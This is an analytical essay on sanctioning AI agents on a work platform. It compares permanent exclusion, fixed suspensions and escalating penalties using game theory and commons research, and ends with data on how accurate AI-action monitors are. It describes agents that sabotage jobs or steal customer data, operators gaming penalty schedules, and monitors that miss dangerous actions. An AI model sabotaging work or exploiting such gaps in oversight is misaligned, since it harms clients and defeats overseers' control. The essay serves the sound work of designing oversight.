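*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) formally analyses lifetime thresholds, which it calls GrimK. Players meet in random pairs and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. After every round, some players leave and newcomers with clean records replace them. A record counts a player's defections, and errors sometimes add a defection when the player cooperated. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K defections on record; otherwise both defect. A player who reaches K has a bad record for life.

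K must not be too low, because with any fixed K, almost all players who stay long enough end up with bad records. If K is too high, a player with a clean record can defect many times without being punished. In one example, players stay for five rounds on average and 2% of cooperative moves are recorded as defections. With K = 1, only 25% of players have good records in the long run. With K = 2, almost 99% do if everyone starts with a clean record. The difference is large because punishing a partner is itself a defection. When K = 1, a player who defects against a partner with a bad record, as the rule requires, gets a bad record too.

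This side effect limits the games in which GrimK works. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of the gain from mutual cooperation:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

Let μ be the share of players with good records, and suppose lives are long and errors are rare. To keep a newcomer from cheating cooperative partners, μ has to be greater than g.

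The other condition concerns a player who is one defection away from a bad record and meets a partner who already has one. The rule tells it to defect, which ruins its record. If it cooperates instead, it loses l now but can go on trading with good partners until it next meets a bad one. That future trade is worth μ + μ² + μ³ + … = μ/(1 − μ). The player follows the rule only if l is larger than this, so μ has to be below l/(1 + l). Both conditions can hold only if

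g < l/(1 + l).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and l is 1/2. GrimK cannot sustain cooperation in this case because g is greater than l/(1 + l), which is 1/3. GrimK can sustain cooperation if g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, but at most 71% of players have good records and only about half of meetings end in mutual cooperation.

A platform can avoid this condition. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that cooperation no longer depends on it if records also show what the partner did, because a justified defection then need not count against anyone. The condition is also unnecessary if players can refuse to deal with a partner, since they then do not need to defect against it. Platforms that exclude agents already work this way. These results again assume long lives and rare errors. One of the proofs relies on readmitting offenders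 after a set number of rounds, so cooperation in a large population does not require permanent exclusion.

### Appeals, stricter proof and grave harm

Defenders of permanent exclusion can accept these numbers and reply that a platform should correct its mistakes through appeals. Suppose that a reviewer reverses 90% of false flags and wrongly reverses 10% of correct ones. The one-flag rule then excludes about 10% of honest agents within 100 tasks instead of 63%, and a harmful agent still completes fewer than six tasks on average. After 1,000 tasks, however, the rule has still excluded 63% of honest agents.

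The platform also has to pay for the reviews and decide whether agents may work while they wait. A reviewer built on another language model would probably share some of the judge's errors, so the 90% figure is optimistic. An appeal does not help the provider that left a debugging line in its script, because the judge was right about the output.

A higher standard of proof avoids the work of reviews but lets more harm through. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 5%. About 10% of honest agents are again excluded within 100 tasks, but a harmful agent now completes 20 tasks on average. Deterrence also weakens. With 27 points of future trade at stake, the expected loss from one harmful task falls from 5.4 points to 1.35, less than the 2 points the agent gains. Permanent exclusion may also make evidence harder to get, because it can deter victims from reporting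 truthfully, as Ali and Miller found in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016).

The third reply is to reserve permanent exclusion for grave harm. Far fewer agents would then face it, but a larger share of them would be innocent. If only 0.5% of agents would cause grave harm, and the judge detects it no more accurately than other harm, ten of every eleven agents it flags are honest.

Excluding all eleven can still be the right decision. It does more good than harm if a gravely harmful job does more than about ten times as much damage as an honest job creates in value. The platform can still admit newcomers unless that ratio exceeds 199. Between these two ratios, a platform has good reason to exclude a flagged agent at once and keep it out until someone has investigated. Less serious flags, which are probably the great majority, would need a different rule.

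## The case for fixed-length suspension

For less serious flags, a platform can use fixed-length suspensions. Once a suspension is long enough to deter harm, making it longer adds no deterrence but hurts honest agents more when the judge flags them by mistake. A platform that knows how much agents could gain from harm can therefore calculate and use the shortest suspension that deters it.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

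The idea comes from the economics of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats by producing more, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

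If the price wars are costly enough, no firm cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms know this and fight them anyway. If they excused low prices because nobody had cheated, a firm could overproduce without risk and the agreement would collapse. In one example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Firms that never cheat then spend about ten weeks in every 50 punishing one another. The figures are close to published estimates for American railways in the 1880s.

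A platform can likewise suspend a flagged agent without believing that it meant harm. Even if nearly all the agents it suspends are honest, the prospect of suspension may be what keeps them honest. The platform can suspend only the flagged agent, whereas the cartel's members cannot single out a suspect and so all suffer together. But the platform has more reason not to carry out its threat. During a price war, no firm gains by holding back its output while the others compete. A platform that earns commission loses money on every suspension, and will be tempted to skip those that seem undeserved. Automatic suspensions remove some of that temptation.

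### Calculating the length

Suppose an honest agent earns v per period, and doing harm would add g to that. A flag suspends the agent for the next N periods, during which it earns nothing. Let V now stand for the discounted value of everything an honest agent earns from today on. After a clean period, the agent's future is worth δV. After a flag, it must first wait N periods, so its future is worth only δ × δᴺV. The loss per flag, ℓ, is the difference:

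ℓ = δ(1 − δᴺ)V.

An honest agent loses this amount with probability a, the false-positive rate. So V = v + δV − aℓ, which rearranges to

(1 − δ)V = v − aℓ.

The left side is the agent's average earnings per period, and aℓ is the amount by which false flags reduce them. Green and Porter derive an equation of the same form, with the profits from ordinary competition in place of zero.

A harmful job raises the chance of a flag from a to b. Harm therefore does not pay if

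g ≤ (b − a)ℓ.

If one harmful job does not pay, a series of them does not pay either, because the agent faces the same choice every time it is free to work. Combining the three equations gives the condition on N:

1 − δᴺ ≥ (1 − δ)g / (δ[(b − a)v − ag]).

The judge in the running example has a = 0.01 and b = 0.2. If δ = 0.99, as for an agent that expects about 100 more periods of work, and g = 2v, the right side is 0.119. A suspension of 12 periods is too short, since 1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114, but 13 periods are enough, since 1 − 0.99¹³ = 0.122.

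Without false flags, an honest agent's future would be worth 100v. With 13-period suspensions it is worth 89v, a loss of about 11%. If the platform permanently excluded agents after one flag, that value would fall to 50v. Both rules deter the harm, but honest agents lose almost five times as much under permanent exclusion.

| Extra gain from a harmful job | Shortest suspension that deters it | Loss to an honest agent |
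|---|---|---|
| 1v | 6 periods | 5% |
| 2v | 13 periods | 11% |
| 4v | 32 periods | 21% |
| 6v | 63 periods | 32% |
| 8v | 132 periods | 42% |
| about 9.45v | permanent exclusion | 50% |

Even permanent exclusion can't deter a gain above about 9.45v, because it takes away only 50v and a harmful job raises the chance of that loss by 19 percentage points. The limit would be higher if the judge made fewer mistakes, because agents that expect to eventually lose their place through a false flag have less reason to protect it.

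### Why the evidence matters more than the length

When a suspension is just long enough to deter, ℓ equals g/(b − a). The cost of false flags to an honest agent, per period, is then

aℓ = ag/(b − a) = g/(b/a − 1).

With g = 2v and b/a = 20, this is 2v/19, or 10.5% of earnings. Rounding up to 13 whole periods raises it slightly. The formula depends on the likelihood ratio b/a, which measures how much more often the judge flags harmful tasks than honest ones. It does not include N or δ.

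Penalties can therefore be short and frequent or long and rare without changing how much honest agents lose. If the platform acts on only one flag in four, chosen at random, it needs suspensions of 65 periods instead of 13, and honest agents again lose about 11%. Permanent exclusion would cause the same loss if the platform applied it to only one flag in eight. Applying it to every flag raises the loss to 50% because the penalty is then far larger than needed to deter a gain of 2v.

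Better evidence reduces the loss to honest agents. The stricter standard of proof considered for permanent exclusion cuts false positives to 0.1% and detection to 5%, which raises the likelihood ratio from 20 to 50. A suspension of 56 periods then deters a gain of 2v, and honest agents lose only 4%. The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing a wider range of bad signals more mildly usually loses efficiency, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

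But the stricter standard reduces the largest gain that exclusion can deter, from 9.45v to about 4.4v, and lets harmful agents work longer before they are first flagged. It suits a platform where temptations are modest and each incident does little damage.

The platform can also reduce the gain, g. For example, if clients mask the names in a customer table before handing it over, a stolen copy sells for less. Halving the gain from 2v to 1v cuts the necessary suspension from 13 periods to 6 and halves the loss to honest agents. Similarly, Green and Porter note that firms in a cartel do best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter.

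### Judging a record instead of one task

Looking at several tasks together also gives better evidence. Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident* (1979) considers offences such as leaving income off a tax return, where the authorities cannot tell forgetfulness from fraud. If the situation arises only once, they must either punish innocent mistakes or let people cheat, but if it recurs, they can limit punishment to people whose past rate of offences is too high to be accidental.

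The margin for bad luck has to shrink at the right speed. If accidents happen at rate α, Rubinstein's rule tolerates a rate of up to

α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t)

after t periods, where k is any number above 1. With k close to 1 and false flags on 1% of tasks, an agent may have up to two flags after 100 tasks, 16 after 1,000 and 121 after 10,000. An honest agent then almost certainly suffers only a finite number of punishments, however long it works. Without any margin, it would suffer them for ever. A margin that never shrank would let a dishonest agent add deliberate offences at a steady rate and almost always escape.

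This improves on a lifetime limit of three flags, which eventually removes nearly every honest agent. Rubinstein's rule is also forgiving, because an agent with a bad record can rebuild a good one. But his players care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, so a temporary run of harm doesn't matter to them, though it matters a lot to a client. Honest work produces about ten flags in 1,000 tasks and the rule tolerates 16, so a saboteur could do about 30 harmful jobs and still expect to stay within the limit. In *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, Escobar and Llanes (2015) found a similar pattern among players whose private circumstances change over time. These players forgive individual aggressions but keep count, and punish when the number looks suspicious.

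*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) combines a review of the record with a penalty of fixed length. An employer pays a worker the same wage for R periods and then counts the worker's successes. If the count falls below the average for honest effort by no more than a set margin, a new review begins. Otherwise the two stop cooperating for M periods and then start afresh. Random variation in the count grows only with the square root of R. Radner let the margin grow faster than that but more slowly than R, so that honest workers were almost certain to pass and the review could still detect persistent slacking. If both sides are patient enough, they do nearly as well as if the employer could see the worker's effort.

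Reviewing tasks in batches can reduce honest agents' losses. Suppose δ = 0.999 and a platform suspends an agent after any single flag. It needs suspensions of 12 periods to deter a gain of 2v, and honest agents lose about 10.5%. If it instead reviews agents after every ten tasks and suspends those with at least two flags, the suspensions must last 146 periods, but they are so rare that honest agents lose only 5.4%. With δ = 0.99, this review would fail because the penalty would have to be worth 127v, and the agent's whole future is worth at most 100v.

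The example works only if agents do not learn of their flags before the review. An agent that knew it had reached its tenth task without a flag could do a harmful job at no risk, since one flag would not fail it. Radner describes the same problem among workers, who coast until the review once they have met their quota and give up if they have fallen too far behind. He suggests rewarding extra successes and making the penalty longer for those who miss the quota by more, though the penalty would then no longer have a fixed length.

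Economists disagree about how much withholding feedback helps cooperation. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that when interest rates are low and monitoring is imperfect, reporting accumulated information sooner reduces the possibilities for cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, prove that for very patient players the benefit of withholding feedback is usually small. They attribute the larger benefits in earlier work to settings where a punishment can only destroy value, not transfer it to someone else. When a platform suspends one agent, others usually take over its jobs, so the newer result may be the better guide. Withholding feedback also has a drawback that these models leave out, because an operator cannot repair a fault that nobody has reported.

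Another limit of reviews on an agent platform is that a harmful agent keeps working until the review is due, which is acceptable if the agent writes sloppy code but not if it steals data. Radner also assumes that luck in one period is independent of luck in the next, so a longer review does not protect an honest agent that the judge misreads every time.

### Agents that do not fit the calculation

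Short, frequent penalties are equivalent to long, rare ones only if every agent responds to incentives, expects the same future and gains the same known amount from causing harm. Each of these assumptions can fail, and when one does, the length of a suspension itself matters.

Some agents do harm whatever the penalty. With the running example's judge, such an agent works for five periods on average before it is flagged and is then suspended for 13, so it spends 72% of its time suspended. An honest agent works for 100 periods on average before a false flag, so it spends 11.5% of its time suspended. The fixed term prevents most of the harm from agents that it cannot deter, but they return after each suspension. Permanently excluding one flagged agent in eight would deter equally well and would remove a persistently harmful agent after about 40 tasks, but a few unlucky honest agents would bear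 all the harm from false flags.

Guerra and Nilssen (2022), in *Optimal sentencing with recurring crimes and adjudication errors*, calculated the best fixed prison term when criminals always reoffend and courts sometimes convict the innocent and acquit the guilty. Prison deters nobody in their model, so a term only prevents crimes while it lasts. Suppose 5% of agents are harmful, and a harmful job costs ten times as much as suspending an honest agent for one period. With the judge from the running example, their formula puts the best suspension at about 13 periods, which happens to match the length that deters a gain of 2v. If a harmful job costs more than 380 times as much as that one-period suspension, the platform should never readmit a flagged agent.

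When the judge becomes less accurate, the two purposes can require opposite changes to the suspension term. If the false-positive rate doubles to 2%, deterring a gain of 2v takes 16 periods, because each flag is weaker evidence and agents have less future income to lose. For agents that nothing deters, the best term falls to about eight periods, because more of the suspended agents are honest. Guerra and Nilssen conclude that missed offences usually shorten the best term as well, but here they lengthen it. If the judge catches only 10% of harmful jobs instead of 20%, the best term rises from 13 periods to 17. A platform therefore needs to know whether its harmful agents respond to penalties before it can decide whether to lengthen or shorten the term.

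Long, rare penalties are especially weak against short-lived agents. An agent that expects only 20 more periods of work has a δ of about 0.95. A 19-period suspension after every flag still deters a gain of 2v. Suspending the agent after only one flag in four cannot deter that gain, because each suspension would have to reduce the agent's future payoff by 42v, and its whole future is worth less than 20v. If the agent expects only ten more periods, even permanent exclusion cannot deter a gain above about 1.6v. The platform then needs a penalty that reaches the operator, such as a deposit or a suspension of all the operator's agents.

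Finally, a platform rarely knows g, because a customer table may be worth a few fees to one operator and a hundred to another. If the platform plans for a gain of 4v when the true figure is 2v, it suspends agents for 32 periods instead of 13, and honest agents lose 21% instead of 11%. If it plans for 2v when the true figure is 4v, it deters nothing, because an operator whose agent does harm at every opportunity and serves every suspension earns 146v over the agent's life, compared with 89v for honest work.

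### Suspension as a fee

The main objection to a fixed term is that an operator can treat suspension as a business expense. The tenth flag brings the same suspension as the first, so an operator who can tolerate one can plan for many. The website Living Economics, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Cooter's 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, describes people who treat sanctions as prices. They discount the penalty by the chance of being caught, then decide how far to comply. A fixed suspension makes this calculation easy because the operator knows the full penalty in advance.

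In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found a similar effect at ten day-care centres in Haifa. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pickups at these centres rose from an average of eight a week to about 16 during the 12 weeks of fines, and stayed high, at about 19 a week, after the centres dropped the fine. Lateness did not change noticeably at the four centres without a fine.

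Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine led parents to believe 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. Before the fine, nobody had told them what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. A platform that announces a 13-period suspension for every flag may likewise reassure operators who had imagined something worse.

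But the fine was small, less than an hour's pay for a babysitter, while the centres charged 1,400 shekels a month. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. If operators stand to lose more from a suspension than they gain from the harm, after allowing for the chance of escaping a flag, even an operator who treats the suspension as a price has reason not to cause the harm. This reply fails if the platform underestimates that gain, g, so a prudent platform would choose a longer term than its estimate requires and accept the greater burden on honest agents.

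The complaint that a fixed term ignores the record is harder to answer. The rule protects honest agents that have collected false flags only because they have worked for a long time, since each flag brings the same suspension. But it also discards strong evidence. If the judge's errors are independent, an honest agent has less than a one in 100,000 chance of five flags in 25 tasks, whereas a persistently harmful agent typically gets that many. A platform that keeps suspensions at a fixed length should still keep the record and investigate any agent flagged that often, because either the operator is accepting the suspensions and continuing the harm, or the judge keeps making the same mistake.

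## The case for escalating penalties

Unlike a fixed term, an escalating penalty depends on the agent's record. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for escalating penalties in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. She compared communities that share forests, fisheries or irrigation canals, and proposed eight design principles that the lasting ones seemed to share. The fifth is that people who break a rule face graduated sanctions from other users or from officials accountable to them. In Ostrom's wording, the penalty depends on "the seriousness and context of the offense" (quoted in Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*), so a ladder that only counts flags is cruder than what she described.

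Two flags are much stronger evidence of harm than one, at least if the judge's errors are independent, so the second penalty should be heavier. A light first penalty also works as a warning. An operator who left a debugging line in a template loses a day of work, hears about the fault and fixes it, and other operators see that somebody is checking. A month's exclusion would achieve little more. If flags continue after the warning, the cause is probably something a warning won't fix, such as a saboteur or a broken agent that nobody maintains.

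An agent can also be found in violation repeatedly because the judge keeps making the same mistake, and an honest agent then gets a heavier penalty each time.

### Evidence from commons and laboratories

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. For 36 cases, they could determine both whether graduated sanctions existed and whether the community managed its resource successfully. Thirteen of the 20 cases with graduated sanctions were successful, compared with four of the 16 without. Success was much more strongly associated with another of Ostrom's principles, that monitors should be users or answer to them. Of the 28 cases with such monitors, 27 were successful, compared with two of the ten without. A platform may therefore gain more from making its judges accountable than from refining its penalties.

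These counts cannot show that graduated sanctions beat fixed ones, because a community without graduated sanctions may have had fixed penalties or none at all. Enforcement also matters. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. They also report a criticism from research in western Zimbabwe, where villagers preferred negotiating a consensus about water to imposing sanctions. Those villagers also shared churches, savings clubs and family ties, which agents run by strangers lack.

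Historical records make graduated sanctions look less important than Ostrom suggested. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examines the written rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons that had each lasted at least 180 years. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind and kept graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource. The study covers only formal rules, since informal warnings left no trace in the archives. De Moor and colleagues add that Ostrom saw initial forgiveness as the important feature of graduated sanctions.

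*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory game in which groups shared a resource. Some groups used strict sanctions, and others used sanctions that grew with a player's history of violations. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The results also partly supported letting groups choose their own sanctions. This is probably the best evidence for Ostrom's principle, but it comes from people, who may respond to a warning differently from software.

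Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, used simulated agents to find out when graduated sanctions would emerge on their own. The agents harvested a shared resource and learned from experience while a planner tried different schedules of fines. When the group lost the money from fines, the planner settled on graduated fines, but only if the agents considered similarity when making decisions. When the planner could return the money to the group, it settled on harsh fines, because they no longer cost the group anything. Agents that voted on the fines set them too high, and no graduated pattern appeared.

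A platform's suspensions fall somewhere between those two kinds of fine. Clients lose the suspended agent's work, but other agents gain the jobs they take over. But the comparison is loose, because the simulated fines grew with the size of a violation rather than with repetition.

How well graduated sanctions work also depends on the setting. *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016) analysed 69 cases to see which combinations of Ostrom's principles are associated with success. Zosh and colleagues summarise it as finding that graduated sanctions are especially useful where rules fit local conditions and people take out in proportion to what they put in. They also cite a theoretical model by Iwasa and Lee (2013) in which graduated sanctions work best when false reports are rare and people differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. The condition that false reports be rare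 poses a problem for recommending escalation as a remedy for unreliable judges.

### A ladder that doubles

Suppose the first flag costs an agent one period of exclusion, the second two, the third four, the fourth eight and so on. After k flags, the agent has sat out

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 periods.

If the judge flags each task with probability p, a task doubles 2ᵏ with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On average, each task therefore multiplies 2ᵏ by (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p, and the expected exclusion after n tasks is

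(1 + p)ⁿ − 1.

The table applies this to the running example, where p is 1% for an honest agent and 20% for a harmful one. In the longer runs, the average is much higher than the median because a few agents with many flags are excluded for very long periods.

| Agent | Doubling ladder, average | Doubling ladder, median | 13-period suspensions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 100 tasks | 1.7 periods | 1 | 13 |
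| Harmful, 20 tasks | 37 | 15 | 52 |
| Harmful, 40 tasks | about 1,470 | 255 | 104 |
| Honest, 1,000 tasks | about 21,000 | 1,023 | 130 |

Over 100 tasks, an honest agent loses about an eighth as much under the ladder as under 13-period suspensions. An agent that keeps causing harm gets little more work after 40 tasks. Early penalties act as warnings and later ones come close to permanent exclusion, so no one has to decide which agents to warn and which to exclude.

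The ladder works this well only because false flags are rare. If the false-positive rate were 2%, an honest agent would lose 6 periods over 100 tasks, still far fewer than the 26 it would lose under 13-period suspensions. At 5%, it would lose about 130 periods on the ladder and 65 under the fixed term. Each false flag increases the penalty for all later ones, so the total time lost grows much faster than the number of errors, which fits Iwasa and Lee's condition.

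Time has the same effect as a high error rate. After 1,000 tasks, the typical honest agent has ten false flags and has spent slightly more time excluded than working. A ladder for long-running agents therefore needs records that fade.

### Letting old flags fade

A sliding window counts only recent flags. If the ladder ignores flags more than 50 tasks old, an honest agent's expected exclusion over 1,000 tasks falls from about 21,000 periods to 16. The window doesn't help a harmful agent in its first 40 tasks, because none of its flags has expired yet.

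Exponential decay instead reduces each flag's weight a little with every task. Suppose a flag loses 2% of its remaining weight per task and a suspension lasts 2ˢ periods, where s is the total weight of earlier flags. An honest agent would lose about 15 periods to suspensions over 1,000 tasks. With decay, no flag suddenly stops counting, but a harmful agent's flags also start losing weight immediately.

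A platform can also clear an agent's whole record after, say, 50 consecutive tasks without a flag. After any given flag, an honest agent has a 61% chance of completing the next 50 tasks without another.

| How flags fade | Honest agent, 1,000 tasks | Harmful agent, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | about 21,000 periods | about 1,470 periods |
| Each flag expires after 50 tasks | 16 | about 1,470 |
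| Each flag loses 2% of its weight per task | 15 | about 210 |
| 50 clean tasks in a row clear the record | 27 | about 1,470 |

The window is lenient towards a patient saboteur, although it looks best in the table. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that sabotages one job in ten does 100 harmful jobs and sits out about 120 periods, only about 100 more than an honest agent. If each harmful job brings an extra 2v, where v is what an honest agent earns per period, the sabotage is profitable. Clearing the record only after clean work is tougher on this agent, which has a 77% chance of another flag within 50 tasks of each one. But an operator could clear a bad record with 50 trivial jobs and then return to valuable ones, so the platform would have to require clean work of a similar kind.

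The window should also be measured in tasks, not time. If flags expired after 50 periods, an agent returning from a 64-period suspension would have a clean record, and penalties would never escalate much beyond that point.

Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases uses a window and decay. Violations within 50 rounds count towards the next step on its ladder, which runs from warnings to a ban. At the higher steps, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, repair it and let it resume. Because some agents keep no memory of earlier sanctions, the protocol lets agents and operators look up an agent's current status. If an agent turns out to have been broken rather than hostile, the protocol can reclassify it retroactively.

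The decay applies to reputation, which Johnson calculates from good and bad outcomes. Both lose 1% of their weight for each round an agent is inactive, so its score stays the same while the evidence behind it shrinks. An agent can't improve a bad reputation by waiting, but new work changes its score faster after a long absence. This also seems sensible for a ladder of penalties, because we can't tell from an excluded agent's inactivity whether anyone has repaired it.

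Johnson's simulation could not test the ladder, as no agent reached even its lowest step in 500 rounds. Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have dealt with bad agents first, or that the thresholds were too lenient. The second explanation is plausible because agents had few chances to offend repeatedly. With 100 agents, two contributions per round and five reviewers per contribution, an average agent made one contribution and about five reviews in any 50 rounds. The reported false-positive rates for sanctions, 3.3% in one scenario and 6.8% in the other, are identical when sanctions are switched off, so they cannot measure sanctions that the protocol imposed.

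### The economists' objection

The classic economic theory of crime, which Gary Becker began in 1968, gives no reason to punish repeat offenders more. Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2018) point out in *Let the Punishment Fit the Criminal* that criminal histories are irrelevant in that theory. If the tenth theft brings the thief the same gain as the first, the same penalty is enough to make it unprofitable.

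The model used for fixed terms supports the objection. A flag must still cost the agent at least 10.5v to deter a gain of 2v, and on a ladder that cost includes the longer suspensions that later flags will now trigger. Any ladder that deters newcomers from this gain must therefore cost honest newcomers at least 10.5% of their earnings, as a fixed term must.

Honest agents lose only 3% under the ladder that starts at one period, but it doesn't deter harm. With δ = 0.99 and flags that never expire, an honest agent loses 2.9v from a first flag and 7.9v from a third. Only the fourth flag, with a loss of 12.3v, is enough to deter harm. An operator gains most by causing harm on every job until the third flag, after about 15 harmful jobs, and then working honestly. This plan is worth 111v, compared with 97v for honest work throughout.

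Suspensions that start at seven periods and double with each flag deter cheating for a gain of 2v. Honest newcomers lose 11% under this scheme, about the same as under 13-period suspensions. It is harder on those who are falsely flagged more than once, because they sit out 14 periods for the second flag and 28 for the third.

Saving the heaviest penalties for later also misses agents that do not stay long. If an operator plans to retire an agent after ten jobs and uses all ten to cause harm, the agent gains an extra 20v and expects to lose only about five periods on the ladder that starts at one. An operator who can register the agent under a new identity may never get past the first steps.

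Defenders of escalation can reply that a platform rarely knows g. If it plans for a gain of 2v and the true figure is 4v, a 13-period suspension never deters the operator. Under the ladder that starts at seven periods, the same operator does best to stop after the second flag, which comes after about ten harmful jobs. A fixed term long enough to prevent those ten jobs would cost honest agents 21% of their earnings instead of 11%. The ladder allows some harm while the platform learns how much deterrence an operator needs, but only agents that collect more flags receive the longer suspensions.

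Escalation also helps when some offences have a temporary cause. Donna and Espín-Sánchez studied trials for water theft in Mula, an irrigation community in south-eastern Spain, between 1851 and 1948. A farmer could steal water by opening a canal gate, but the flooded field revealed the theft. The judges could fine a thief up to 25 pesetas, about a week's wages, plus the value of the water. The average fine was five pesetas, about a day's wages, yet theft was rare. Repeat offenders paid more than first-time offenders for the same crime.

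Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that some farmers stole water out of greed and others because a drought threatened their trees and they had no money to buy it. A heavy fine for everyone would have kept poor farmers from saving their trees, while a light one would have encouraged the greedy. A light first fine that rose with each repeat offense let a desperate farmer steal once. It also deterred opportunists, because a farmer who stole without needing to would face a higher fine for stealing in a later drought, when the need might be real. Repeat offenders were more likely to be greedy, because a poor farmer no longer needed to steal once the rain came.

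Accidental faults on a platform are like the drought in that they are usually temporary, ending once an operator repairs them. There is less reason to tolerate a deliberate first offence, because an agent that steals a customer table has no need comparable to that of a farmer who takes water to save his trees. Mula's judges also knew who had taken the water, whereas a platform's judge may be wrong about both the first flag and the second. Penalties varied within Spain too. Donna and Espín-Sánchez cite the historian Glick's work on fifteenth-century Castellón, where water theft was more common and even people caught several times in one year were not punished heavily.

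### A simulation of the three kinds of exclusion

Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues at Imperial College London also found, in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, that escalation helps most when nobody knows how long a sanction should last. They simulated 90 agents trying to survive a 60-level pit with an enemy on each level. A third of the agents were selfless, a third collective and a third selfish. In each round of battle, an agent could fight, defend or cower. Cowering was safer for the agent but left the others to face the enemy. After a victory, the survivors divided up weapons, shields and potions, of which there were never enough.

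The agents elected a leader and voted on rules for when members had to fight or defend. The leader could bar those who disobeyed from the shared supplies for a number of levels. If the leader barred too few members, weapons were wasted on agents that would not use them, but barring too many left the group poorly armed. Exclusion therefore hurt the group as well as the offender, just as suspending a productive agent hurts a platform.

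Blackledge and colleagues compared three ways of setting the length:

- Fixed: every offence brought the same exclusion.
- Dynamic: the leader lengthened the exclusion by one level for unusually healthy offenders and shortened it by one for unusually weak ones.
- Graduated: each repeat offence added one level, up to a maximum.

They ran the simulation 30 times for each rule and length and recorded the average level the group reached. They also compared exclusions that continued after a change of leader with ones that a new leader could drop.

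When exclusions outlasted the leader, the best fixed term was four levels, and terms of seven or more did as badly as no sanctions. When new leaders could drop exclusions, the best fixed term was two levels, and long terms did less damage because few offenders served them in full. The dynamic rule did better than fixed terms when the initial length was short, but it also failed when that length was long. Under the graduated rule, survival rose until the maximum reached five levels, then stopped rising.

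According to the abstract, graduated sanctions outperform the alternatives, but the detailed results are more modest. At the best exclusion length, about four levels, all three rules did equally well. Graduated exclusion had an advantage only when the chosen length was too long, and part of that advantage comes from how the comparison works. A setting of ten meant ten levels for every offence under the fixed rule, but only a maximum of ten under the graduated rule. Raising that maximum beyond five changed nothing, because agents had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels before they could face five, and they never got further.

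The simulation left out false accusations, so it could not test whether a light first penalty protects the innocent. Its agents followed fixed rules and did not learn from being excluded. Graduated sanctions did better at long settings because they left more of the group armed, not because offenders reformed.

Blackledge and colleagues still prefer graduated sanctions, partly because a group facing a single struggle for survival cannot run trials to find the best fixed penalty length. A platform can adjust penalty lengths from month to month, so it needs graduated sanctions less, unless the gains from causing harm change faster than it can estimate them.

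## How far reports and judgments of harm can be relied on

A platform imposes every penalty in response to a flag. The calculations so far assume a judge that flags 1% of honest tasks and 20% of harmful ones, but measured error rates vary too widely for any one pair of figures to represent them. Many flags also begin with a report from another agent, which may have reasons to lie or keep quiet.

### What tests of judges have found

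One of the more accurate monitors checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor's first stage, a fast filter, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter stops, reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 such actions from real sessions.

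In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A judge could make the same mistake about the database agent if the job description mentioned a backup server without saying that customer data could go there.

The full monitor blocks dangerous actions about 200 times as often as harmless ones, compared with 20 times for the judge in the running example. But these rates are per action, and a job can take many actions. If 50 of them go through the monitor, an honest agent has an 18% chance of at least one false block, so a platform that suspended agents for every block would often suspend honest ones. Anthropic can accept this rate because an agent that is falsely blocked can usually just look for a safer way to do the job. The system stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

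Other monitors raise far more false alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set and found that between 39% and 58% were about safe behaviour. The running example, in which 49% of flagged agents are honest, is therefore not unduly pessimistic. The share of false alarms would be even higher on a platform where harmful behaviour is rarer than in the test sets.

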